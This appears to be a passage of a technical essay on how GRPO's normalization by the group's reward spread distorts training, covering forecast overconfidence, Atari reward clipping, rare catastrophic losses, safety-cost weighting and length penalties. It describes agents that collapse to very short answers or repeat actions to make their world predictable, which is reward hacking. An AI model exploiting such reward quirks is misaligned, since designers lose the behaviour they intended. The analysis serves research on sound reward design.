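Forecasting researchers have largely dropped the division. *AlphaBet*'s main models omit it, and the paper lists *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) among earlier systems that did the same. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) use Dr. GRPO, which also omits it, so that the updates keep the scale the scoring rule gives them. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with five different proper rules and tested it on 965 news questions. The untrained model had a calibration error of 0.110, while the trained versions ranged from 0.043 with the logarithmic rule to 0.095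 with a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50%. Most of these results come from single runs, and three of the authors are again from Lightning Rod Labs. The choice of rule would have mattered much less if they had kept the division, because clustered forecasts would then get the same update under all five rules.

### Rewards that don't depend on the outcome

The mechanism needs a reward that chance can change after the model has answered, so another remedy is to remove chance from the reward. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, did this by training on market prices. Levy took the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading and treated each price m as the true probability. The reward for a forecast q was

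m × log q + (1 − m) × log(1 − q),

which is highest at q = m. Levy kept GRPO's division. But every forecast on a given question now has one fixed score, so there is a single spread to divide by. With clustered forecasts, the push is upward when they are below m and downward when they are above it, and the forecasts stop at m. The division again affects only how much each question counts.

Training raised the average score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from −1.66 to −0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model without this training, scored −0.62. A model trained this way can't learn to correct the market's mistakes, because it gets the highest reward for repeating them.

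Training on market prices reduces the distortion, but removes it completely only if the model can tell apart questions with different prices. Suppose three questions look alike to the model, but traders, who know more, price them at 10%, 10% and 70%. Without the division, and with a Brier or logarithmic reward, the model learns to forecast the average price of 30%. With the division, each group of forecasts shifts the model equally strongly, however far the forecasts are from the price. Two groups shift it down toward 10% and one shifts it up, so it settles near the median, 10%. An outcome is equivalent to a price of 0% or 100%, and the median of many outcomes is whichever is more common.

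Levy had chosen prices partly because of an experiment with grade-school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one model for coming close to the answer and another only for the format of its answers. For a third, Levy replaced each answer with the result of a weighted coin flip, so that an answer of 60 became 100 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise. After training, the model rewarded for closeness gave the original answer about 75% of the time, and the model rewarded only for format did so about 67.5% of the time. The coin-flip model averaged 65% over several runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so training on the flips seemed to hurt accuracy more than it helped.

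Levy attributed this to noise, which surely slows learning, but with the division in place, the coin flips also push a model's forecast toward 100 when it should be 60. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted keeping the division and said it had weakened the thesis's results on training with outcomes.

Another of Levy's runs fits the mechanism less well. Models trained on resolved questions, with access to old versions of Wikipedia articles, ended up predicting 50% for every question, which Levy again attributes to noise. A push of 2p − 1 would leave them there only if they had found almost nothing to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones and about half the events happened.

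Chai and colleagues reward the forecaster with grades from a second language model, which isn't shown how the event turned out. The second model grades the forecaster's searches, use of evidence and reasons for its probabilities. The researchers trained one model with PPO and one with GRPO on these grades. Of the GRPO model's 29 forecasts with at least 90% confidence, 27 were right, and the PPO model's 26 forecasts above 90% were all right. The model they started from had been right on 77% of its forecasts above 80% confidence. Because the grades don't depend on the outcome, neither does their spread within a group, so dividing by that spread does no harm of this kind. Unlike a proper scoring rule, this reward doesn't guarantee honest probabilities. If the grader scores bold forecasts higher, the model will learn to make them.

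Some models trained on outcomes with a method called GRPO have nevertheless become better calibrated. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions with a Brier reward, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The method's name doesn't show whether the run used the division, since *AlphaBet* also calls its version GRPO. Even with the division, calibration could improve in a run this short (33 training steps), because forecasts that start far apart can get closer to the truth before the push to the extremes takes over.

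### Distorted weights that depend on the group

GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the two outcomes the wrong weights, but the error is usually in the opposite direction from the one prospect theory describes in people. The table shows the false target when all the forecasts are close to the truth, alongside the human weights for gains that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992.

| True probability | GRPO's target | Human weight |
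|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 18.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 31.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 42.1% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 53.4% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 71.2% |

GRPO gives rare events too little weight, the opposite of the human tendency. But on tasks marked right or wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards produced an arcsine curve that looked much like the curve describing how people weight probabilities.

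It is harder to tell whether this is also reference dependence, because GRPO compares each score with the group's mean. That mean has no effect here, because adding a constant to every score in a group doesn't change the advantages, as on tasks marked right or wrong. There is also no loss aversion, because for a given outcome, scores equally far above and below the mean get equal and opposite advantages.

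But the spreads depend on the other forecasts in the group, so changing those can reverse which of two forecasts training favors, even though the two forecasts' own scores under each outcome stay the same. With p = 0.7 again, a Brier reward and a large group, if half the forecasts are 0.7 and half are 0.9, the average advantage is −0.4 for 0.7 and +0.4 for 0.9, so training favors the overconfident forecast. If a third of the forecasts are 0.1, a third 0.7 and a third 0.9, the averages are +0.37 for 0.7 and +0.23 for 0.9, so training favors the true probability.

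This passes the test for genuine dependence, in which the comparison group changes while the rewards stay fixed. Which forecasts the training favors depends on the other forecasts in the group, through the spread of their scores. The division therefore distorts the weighting of outcomes in a way that depends on the comparison group, but it doesn't create a reference point that separates gains from losses, as in prospect theory.

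The group is used only during training, but the model remains overconfident afterward. If a model assigns a 99% probability to events that happen 70% of the time, someone who trusted it would pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, and at that price would lose 29 cents on average.

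## Rare large losses and rare large wins

Dividing by the spread made forecasts overconfident because a large loss on the less likely outcome counted no more than a small gain on the more likely one. The same can happen with any reward that is usually a small gain but occasionally a large loss, or usually a small loss but occasionally a large gain. Engineers ran into a simpler version of this problem when they first trained neural networks to play video games.

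### Clipped rewards in Atari games

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used one algorithm and one learning rate for seven games whose scores differ greatly in scale. To make this work, it changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. The paper warned that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. DQN, a later and better-known version of the agent, limited rewards to the range from −1 to 1, and reward clipping became common practice for Atari games.

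In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600 (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018, *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets*). After clipping, each is worth 1, so three pellets are worth more than a ghost. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes clipped rewards as only partially observable, because the agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if all the nonzero rewards are larger than 1, the agent maximizes how often it scores instead of how much. This often works anyway, because collecting many rewards of any size suits the design of many Atari games, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes.

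Clipping also creates a reference point. Suppose rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, and an agent chooses once between a sure 0 and a gamble that gives +1 with probability 0.99 and −200 with probability 0.01. The gamble loses 1.01 on average. After clipping, the loss of 200 becomes a loss of 1, so the gamble averages 0.98 and the agent takes it. If the designer adds 200 to every outcome, the sure option gives 200 and the gamble gives 201 or 0. After clipping, the sure option is worth 1 and the gamble averages 0.99, so the agent takes the sure option. This is genuine reference dependence, because moving only the zero point of the score changed the choice. It arises because clipping, like a kink placed after the baseline, bends the reward at a fixed point.

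### How Pop-Art changed the play

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, proposed Pop-Art as a replacement for clipping. A Q-learning agent trains its network to predict a target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Pop-Art keeps a running mean μ and a running standard deviation σ of these targets and trains the network on (target − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that every prediction, converted back into game points, stays the same. For example, with μ = 10 and σ = 10, an output of 2 means 30 points. If μ and σ both rise to 20, the adjustment changes that output to 0.5, which still means 30 points.

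At any moment, Pop-Art uses the same μ and σ for every action, so it doesn't change which action is best. It makes large and small scores manageable for the network without changing their relative value.

van Hasselt and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games with clipping and with Pop-Art. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the valuable mothership quickly and move on to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points in the long run. The researchers suggest that the Pop-Art agent did worse because both agents discounted rewards more than about a dozen seconds away. Overall, Pop-Art did at least as well on 32 of the 57 games, with a median difference of only 0.4 percentage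 points but a mean difference of 34. Removing a distortion from the objective doesn't guarantee a better score when the algorithm has other limitations.

The benefit was clearer when one agent learned all 57 games at once. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) kept a separate mean and standard deviation for each game. With unclipped rewards, the median score was 107.0% of a human player's with Pop-Art and 0.3% without it. Without Pop-Art, games with large scores dominated the updates.

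*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested Pop-Art on a simple game called Catch and found that it helped when rewards were very large but not when they were very small. With all rewards multiplied by 1,000, an ordinary algorithm scored 0.002, and the same algorithm with Pop-Art scored 0.996. With rewards divided by 1,000, both versions stayed near the level of random play.

GRPO also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but it computes both from a small group of answers, one of which may be the rare loss. Pop-Art's statistics change more slowly. If the agent always takes the gamble with the rare loss of 200, and each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running averages, the running standard deviation is about 20. One more loss raises it by about 0.5%, so Pop-Art divides the loss and the wins by almost the same number. In a GRPO group of eight answers,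 one loss can raise the divisor from 0.5 to 66.

### No advantage can exceed √(G − 1)

This limits how much any single answer can count. Let G be the number of answers in the group and d the gap between one answer's reward and the group mean.

1. The gaps of all the answers sum to zero, so the gaps of the other G − 1 answers sum to −d.
2. Numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. The squares of the other gaps therefore sum to at least d²/(G − 1).
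3. The variance is the average of all G squares, so it is at least (d² + d²/(G − 1))/G, which simplifies to d²/(G − 1).
4. The standard deviation is therefore at least |d|/√(G − 1), and the advantage, d divided by the standard deviation, cannot exceed √(G − 1) in size.

The limit is 2.65 for a group of eight, 3.87 for 16 and 7.94 for 64. An answer reaches it whenever all the others have equal rewards. If seven answers earn 0 and one earns −1, that one gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38 each. The advantages would be the same if it earned −200 or −2 million. Software that divides the sum of squares by G − 1 instead of G gives slightly smaller numbers, 2.47 and 0.35, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out.

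Pop-Art has a similar limit. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if each new target has weight β in the running averages, no normalized target can exceed √((1 − β)/β). Setting β = 1/G gives √(G − 1). But with β = 0.0001 the limit is about 100, so a rare disaster can count for much more.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove the same limit for GRPO and study its effect on the other answers. As one reward becomes more extreme, the differences between the other answers' advantages shrink toward zero. They took saved groups of 16 answers and shifted one reward in each by 16 times the standard deviation of all the saved rewards. With GRPO, the other answers kept only 3.5% of the differences between their advantages, compared with 52% under Li and colleagues' method, which limits the influence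 of extreme rewards. This is sensible if an extreme reward is a scoring error, which they consider likely, but it is the wrong remedy if the disaster really happened.

### A losing gamble that training favors

Suppose a model can answer a request in two ways. One always earns 0. The other is the gamble that earns +1 with probability 0.99 and −200 with probability 0.01. A coding agent might face a similar choice if a shortcut usually saves a little time but occasionally deletes a customer's data. The model currently uses each option half the time, and each training group contains eight sampled answers.

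To find the direction of training, add up the advantages of all the gambles in a group. If this total is positive on average, the update makes gambling more likely. Without the division, the expected total is

(G − 1) × ½ × ½ × (−1.01) = 7 × 0.25 × (−1.01) = −1.77,

so training correctly favors the sure 0.

In a group with four gambles and four sure answers, dividing by the standard deviation can make a loss of 200 count for less than four small wins. If every gamble wins, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each gamble gets an advantage of +1, for a total of +4. If one gamble loses, the standard deviation is about 66. The loser gets −2.65 and each of the three winners gets +0.39, for a total of −1.49. Without the division, the two totals would have been +2 and −98.5.

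Averaging over all possible groups gives these totals:

| | Groups without a loss (96.1%) | Groups with a loss (3.9%) | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +1.75 | −87.7 | −1.77 |
| With the division | +3.71 | −1.31 | +3.51 |

The division reverses the direction of training, which now favors a gamble that loses money on average. The reversal doesn't require an even split. For any number of gambles from one to seven in a group of eight, the expected total is positive with the division and negative without it. If training follows the average update, the model ends up always gambling if the division is used and never gambling if it isn't.

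A larger loss does not change this. If the gamble loses a million instead of 200, its average payoff falls to about −9,999, but the expected total with the division falls by less than 0.001. Making the loss frequent enough does help, but with an evenly split policy, training still favors a gamble that fails a quarter of the time, no matter how large the loss.

Larger groups help only if they are large enough to contain several losses. With groups of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, 73% of groups contain no loss and the sign is still wrong. With groups of 1,000, which contain five losses on average, the sign is right. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch of questions, which *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* compares with dividing group by group, would also help if the batch contains enough losses.

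Reversing the sign of every reward gives a long shot that loses 1 with probability 0.99 and wins 200 with probability 0.01, for an average of +1.01. Every advantage also changes sign, so the expected totals are +1.77 without the division and −3.51 with it, and GRPO would train the model to turn down a bet with a positive average reward.

All of these figures are calculated, not taken from a real incident. They assume fresh samples, a model that can't tell in advance which gambles will fail, and a reward with no upper or lower limit. Checkers that mark mathematics answers right or wrong never produce a reward of −200, so the calculation matters more for agents whose rewards include money, damage or penalties for accidents.

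As with the forecasts, GRPO's error is the opposite of the one that prospect theory attributes to people. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a 1% chance of a loss is weighted as if it were about 4%, and a 1% chance of a gain as if it were 5.5%. Someone whose choices fit these estimates values the first gamble at about −8.5 and the long shot at about +3.7, so they turn down the first and take the second. A model trained with GRPO would do the opposite.

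Changing the comparison group can change which option training favors. Moving the zero point, which mattered with clipping, has no effect here. Suppose the designer adds one fixed answer worth −200 to every group, only for comparison. Every group then has a large spread whether or not a gamble fails, and with an evenly split policy, training favors the sure 0. The available outcomes are the same, so the choice depends on the group, as it did with the forecasts.

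### Safety costs that share a divisor

Designers often want an agent to earn a high reward while keeping certain accidents rare. A standard approach assigns a penalty to each kind of accident and subtracts λ times that penalty from the reward. The multiplier λ rises while accidents exceed a chosen limit and falls once they drop below it.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, examined what happens when GRPO normalizes the combined number. Write σ for a component's own standard deviation within a group and σ_S for that of the combined number. Each component, measured in its own standard deviations, then has an effective weight of

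λ × σ / σ_S.

Raising the multiplier on one cost also changes σ_S, and with it the size of every other component's contribution.

The multipliers matter only in groups where both the reward and the accident cost vary. If no answer in a group reaches the goal but some have accidents, the combined number varies only through the accident cost. Then σ_S = λσ, and the cost has an effective weight of 1 whether λ is 0.01 or 0.9. If no answer has an accident but some reach the goal, the reward has an effective weight of 1 even when its multiplier is close to zero.

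Girgis and colleagues call this a distortion of the intended trade-off, which is true across groups, because each group has a different divisor. Within one group, however, dividing by σ_S leaves the ratio between reward and cost exactly as the designer set it, in the original units.

To fix this, they normalize the reward and each cost separately, then multiply each by its weight and add the results. An accident cost with a weight of 0.01 then counts at 1% of its normalized size in every group. They acknowledge that this doesn't preserve the original objective exactly, because each component is still divided by a number that varies between groups.

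The first comparison of the two versions used a 10-by-10 grid where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, with a 1% limit on each kind of violation. With the shared divisor, both violation rates dropped almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small, so the agent was more cautious than the designers had asked. With separate divisors, the rates rose toward the limit, and learning was more stable across five runs. In a test with weights fixed by hand, a lava weight of only 0.01 made the agent with the shared divisor avoid lava almost completely. With separate divisors, lava visits fell gradually as the weight increased. Both results fit the case where an accident penalty counts in full however small its multiplier.

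In a driving simulation, the shared divisor had the opposite effect. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes, with progress and comfort as the main reward. The constraints required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The table shows scores from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

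| | Before reinforcement learning | Shared divisor | Separate divisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the drivable area | 0.789 | 0.887 | 0.928 |
| Avoids at-fault collisions | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| Progress | 0.836 | 0.868 | 0.796 |
| Overall, real scenes | 0.651 | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Overall, synthetic scenes | 0.444 | 0.436 | 0.516 |

The first three rows are for real scenes. With the shared divisor, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, and the weight on the main reward fell almost to zero. The model still kept improving its progress and never reached the 99% target in training. The formula predicts this if many groups contained plans that differed only in progress. With separate divisors, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress fell as its weight did.

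However, neither version came close to 99% on the drivable area in the test, and PPO with the same constraints scored slightly higher on the synthetic scenes, at 0.536. Separate normalization fixes a weakness of GRPO but doesn't make it clearly the best method for the task.

Splitting the reward also helps with the rare loss, as long as the designer sets the weights by hand. If the designer gives each win a reward of 1 and each disaster a penalty of 1, normalizes them separately, and then multiplies the penalty by 200, the expected total for the gambles is about −6.8 in groups of eight from the evenly split policy. Training then favors the sure 0. The √(G − 1) limit no longer cancels the weight, because the weight comes after normalization. But training still turns against the gamble too early, once the weight exceeds about 70, while the average payoff turns negative only when the loss exceeds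 99. A designer who weighted a loss of 80 at 80 would get a model that refuses a slightly profitable gamble.

### Penalties outside the normalization

A designer can also leave the safety penalty out of the normalization. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that talks with a simulated dementia patient. A second model checks each conversation for serious violations, such as endorsing something dangerous. Conversations that pass keep their normal advantage, but one that fails gets a fixed advantage of −λ at every turn, regardless of how well it did otherwise or how the rest of the group did.

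Adding only this veto to an existing method reduced violations from 7.6% to 2.8% of test conversations. Care quality fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Song and colleagues attribute to a more conservative policy. Their full method, which also gives feedback after each turn and replaces standard scores with ranks, reached 2.1% violations and a quality of 0.82. Removing the veto from the full method raised violations to 6.8% but left quality at 0.82, so most of the safety improvement comes from the veto.

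They also state that a violating conversation always gets a lower advantage than a clean one, but only a λ above 5 guarantees this. A clean conversation's advantage is the sum of five ranked scores, each between −1 and 1, so it can fall as low as −5.

Placing violations last in their group is still not enough when violations are rare. If we normalize only the wins in the earlier gamble and subtract a fixed penalty from the advantage of each disaster, the penalty must exceed about 180 before training favors the sure 0. Ordinary advantages in groups of eight never exceed 2.65. A penalty of 10 would put every disaster last in its group, but training would still favor the gamble because 96% of groups contain no disaster.

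*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) trains an agent to manage the engine and battery of a hybrid vehicle over 3,605 steps. The agent must finish with the battery charge inside a target band. After normalization, the method subtracts a penalty for missing the band and adds a bonus for hitting it. During training, it multiplies the penalty's weight by a factor above 1 if too few runs in a batch hit the band and reduces the weight otherwise, keeping it within fixed limits.

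Rownak and colleagues prove that violating runs get a lower average advantage than successful ones if the weight exceeds twice the largest normalized advantage, divided by the smallest violation in the batch. Because a normalized advantage can't exceed √(G − 1), a designer can compute a sufficient weight in advance. With eight runs, and violations at least as large as the tolerance band, a weight above 5.3 is enough. A run that barely misses the band could require a much larger weight. The guarantee covers only batches that contain both kinds of run, so it doesn't rule out the losing gamble.

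In the experiments, an average of 75.4% of runs hit the band after training settled, compared with 27.4% for PPO with multipliers, and the return was within 3.7% of the best possible. The two methods also differ in how they estimate advantages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from putting the penalty outside the normalization.

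## Groups in which every answer fails

With rewards of 0 and 1, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. On hard tasks this wastes many samples, and designers often add partial credit for things like brevity or the right format. The wrong answers then earn slightly different rewards, and GRPO divides those differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, however small it is.

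### A failure that counts as much as a success

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, studied a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus

λ × (length in characters / 512),

with the penalty capped at λ. Suppose λ = 0.3 and a group contains five wrong answers of different lengths.

| Length | Reward | Advantage with the division | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
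| 85 | −0.05 | +1.41 | +0.125 |
| 192 | −0.11 | +0.71 | +0.06 |
| 299 | −0.175 | 0 | 0 |
| 405 | −0.24 | −0.71 | −0.06 |
| 512 | −0.30 | −1.41 | −0.125 |

In a group with two right answers and three wrong ones, length aside, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.22 with the division and 0.6 without it. GRPO pushes harder toward the shortest answer in the all-wrong group than toward either right answer in this one. Without the division, the push toward a right answer is almost five times as strong as the push toward that shortest wrong answer.

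Choosing a smaller λ doesn't help. If every answer fails and answer i earns partial credit λ × s_i, its advantage is

λ × (s_i − mean of s) / (λ × spread of s),

and λ cancels. In a group with both right and wrong answers, most of the spread comes from the difference between 1 and 0, so there a smaller λ does weaken the penalty. The accident penalties that Girgis and colleagues studied cancelled in the same way when no answer reached the goal.

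The cancellation also occurs when every answer is right. Arora and Zanette considered this case in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), with rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1 depending on the answer's length. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest answer gets an advantage of √3 (about 1.73) for every α. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model dividing by the standard deviation, its answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy fell sharply.

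### Three filtering rules

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws new questions to replace them. Common training software lets engineers choose which number this filter checks. If they choose the total reward, including the brevity penalty, a group of wrong answers has varied rewards and passes the filter.

Yu compared training with no filter, with a filter on the total reward, and with a filter on the right-or-wrong mark. Each run trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters for 40 steps, with five answers per question and λ = 0.3. The table shows final accuracy.

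| Method, model and task | No filter | Filter on total reward | Filter on the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1.5B, GSM8K | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.754 |
| GRPO, 1.5B, MATH | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.524 |
| GRPO, 7B, MATH | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.647 |
| Dr. GRPO, 1.5B, GSM8K | 0.718 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
| Dr. GRPO, 7B, MATH | 0.675 | 0.639 | 0.665 |

The first row averages four runs per rule, and every other figure comes from a single run. The smaller model started at about 0.715 on GSM8K, so training under the first two rules destroyed an ability it already had. Its answers shrank to 3 to 18 tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH shrank to one or two. Before the collapse, the filter on total reward removed about 2 of the 32 groups in each batch, while the filter on the mark removed 16 to 24.

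The first two rules failed again with λ at 0.1 or 0.5, in one run each. The collapse came faster with a larger λ, which the cancellation alone can't explain. The cause is probably the groups that still contain a right answer, because λ still has an effect there.

To check that the result didn't depend on how the filter was implemented, Yu also used an existing DAPO trainer and changed only the filter setting. Accuracy ended at 0.160 when the filter used the total reward and 0.763 when it used the mark, again in one run each. With the total reward, the trainer never had to draw a second batch of questions, and it gave no warning.

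Two other shaping rewards did no harm, though each was tested with only one run per rule. One gave higher scores to longer wrong answers, and final accuracy was between 0.736 and 0.754. The other gave higher scores to wrong answers that contained the expected answer marker, and accuracy was between 0.736 and 0.769. GRPO should amplify these rewards just as much when every answer fails. But a model can still solve the problem while padding its answer or adding a marker, whereas it has no room to reason in three tokens.

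The risk of collapse also depends on how often the model fails. The 7-billion-parameter model already answered 91.3% of GSM8K problems correctly, and at most one group in 32 had only wrong answers, so Yu expected little pressure toward collapse.

### Penalizing only the right answers

Designers can avoid the problem in all-wrong groups by applying the length penalty only to correct answers, as Arora and Zanette do. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that restricting a length reward this way gave higher accuracy and shorter answers than applying it to all answers.

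Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, compared such designs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with groups of 16. Every method that varied a wrong answer's reward continuously with its length eventually collapsed. With the simplest method, which subtracted up to 0.3 from every answer's reward in proportion to its length, accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 88.8% to 68.0%, and the average answer shrank from 5,553 tokens to 561. They also report a collapse when the weight on wrong answers was only 0.01. That result is harder to interpret because the printed formula for those runs gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, while their analysis assumes the opposite.

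No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed √15, or about 3.87. Lee and colleagues are therefore wrong to blame the collapse partly on advantages that grow without limit as wrong answers become similar in length. In their own example with two wrong answers, both advantages have a magnitude of exactly 1. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the pressure to shorten answers at full strength even as the differences in length shrink.

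Applying the length penalty only to right answers was safer but not reliable. One of the two runs ended at 84.4% accuracy with answers less than half their original length, and the other fell to 59.6%. The cause may be groups in which every answer is right, because rewards then differ only by length, as in Arora and Zanette's calculation.

Changing the normalization can help too. When *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) combined a length penalty with GRPO, accuracy fell by 2.71 percentage points, but accuracy rose by 4.87 points with REINFORCE++, which divides advantages by their spread across the whole batch.

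### Agents that made their world predictable

Other kinds of partial credit besides brevity can also take over. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) rewarded language-model agents for predicting their next observation. The title refers to a puzzle about theories in which the brain minimizes surprise: why don't creatures sit in a dark room forever?

The main experiments used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent gets 10 for completing a task within 50 steps and 0 otherwise. At each step, Wang added

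λ × (current prediction score − previous prediction score),

where the score runs from 0 to 1 and λ was usually 0.1. Over an episode these terms add up to λ times the last score minus the first, which can never exceed 0.1. Beside a reward of 10, that looks harmless.

But the training software normalizes individual steps rather than episode totals, pooling up to 200 steps from a group of four attempts. When all four attempts fail, the steps differ only in their prediction rewards and a small penalty for invalid actions. The division used in normalization turned these differences into advantages of 5 to 9 in size, compared with about 0.1 without it.

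Wang proves that λ cancels out of the advantages if the prediction reward supplies most of the spread. λ also has almost no effect if the penalty for invalid actions dominates, because the prediction reward then hardly matters. The advantages would depend on λ only if the two terms contributed similar amounts. In runs with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages reached 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and the agents finished with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. We can't tell from these runs which of the two terms was responsible, but agents with the same penalty and no prediction reward never collapsed.

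Models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all collapsed. The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose to 34% by step 25 but fell to zero by step 85, when its predictions were perfectly accurate. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy one, and visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode instead of 4.6. As the agent succeeds less often, more groups contain only failures, so predictability drives more of the training, which lowers the success rate further.

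Wang tested several remedies on the 4-billion-parameter model. The table shows success rates over 140 games.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 42.9% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 0.7% |
| The same, dropping groups in which every attempt fails | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward, without the division | 52.9% |
| Neither the prediction reward nor the division | 57.9% |

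Each figure comes from one training run and has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, not counting differences between runs. Wang calls the filter a partial rescue because it finished about 10 points below ordinary GRPO in the smaller tests during training. On the 140 games the gap is only 2 points, so the filter may work better than Wang's description suggests. The last two rows give no sign that adding the prediction reward helped.

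Reducing λ to zero early, while the agent was still improving, prevented the collapse. A slower reduction did not, and the decline began when λ had already fallen to about 0.068. That fits the cancellation, since reducing λ has no effect until it is zero or nearly zero. Removing the division after a collapse didn't help either, and the agent completed no tasks in testing over 50 further steps. By then every attempt failed and every prediction was right, so the agent had nothing left to learn from.

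The same thing happened in WebShop, a simulated online store where agents earn partial scores and groups rarely consist of outright failures. In its easier version, success was 60.4% without the prediction reward, 1.0% with it, and 59.4% when the reward was kept but the division was removed. Partial credit can therefore dominate training whenever it supplies most of the spread in a group's rewards, and a group of complete failures is only the extreme case.

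Wang also replaced the prediction scores with random numbers of the same variance. Success in the training tests fell to 23.4%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO, but the agent never collapsed completely. Amplifying random scores slows learning, but the agent can't learn a habit that raises them.

### When ranking failures helps

Learning from failures can be useful if the better failures are closer to success. *Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robot arms with a reward of 1 for success plus 0.2 times a quality score between 0 and 1. The score was higher when the robot pressed less hard on objects it wasn't supposed to touch. Any success still earned more than any failure. The method subtracted the mean reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward, without dividing by the spread.

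On four tasks, this method needed 22% to 56% fewer attempts to match the best success rate of GRPO with 0/1 rewards. A robot that knocks things over is more likely to fail, so learning to fail without knocking things over brings it closer to succeeding. When Deng and colleagues put the division back, training became less stable and the reduction in attempts was smaller and less consistent.

Leaving out the division can also cause problems. *GDPO* (2026) describes a model trained to call software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, 76% of its outputs had the correct format under GRPO, but none did without the division. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it. The division can therefore amplify a small reward that the designer cares about, as well as one meant only to break ties.

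### Beating other failures, or a new price for brevity

Subtracting the group mean gives the failed answer with the highest reward a positive advantage, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes that advantage large. To separate these two effects, suppose a model can either reason at length about a question and be right with probability p, or make a short guess that is always wrong. A right answer gets a reward of 1, a long failure gets 0, and a short guess gets 0.01 for brevity. Reasoning has the higher average reward whenever p is above 1%.

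Dr. GRPO handles this case correctly. In a group of failures, a short guess still scores above the mean, but its positive advantage is tiny and is outweighed by the occasional right answer in other groups. The mean cancels out on average, so training favors reasoning exactly when p is above 1%.

GRPO needs a much higher chance of success. In a group of two, with one reasoned answer and one guess, the better answer gets +1 and the other −1, so training favors reasoning only if p is above 50%. In groups of five, from a model that reasons half the time, the threshold is about 35%. Cutting the brevity bonus to 0.0001 hardly changes either figure. (Dropping groups without a right answer overshoots slightly, because training then favors reasoning even when p is below 1%.)

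The threshold also depends on the other answers in the group. With p = 40% and groups of five, GRPO favors reasoning if the model currently reasons half the time, but favors guessing if it reasons one time in ten. In the second case, most groups that contain a reasoned answer contain just one, which gets an advantage of +2 if right and −2 if wrong. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the shift meets the test for genuine dependence on the comparison group, as the forecasts did.

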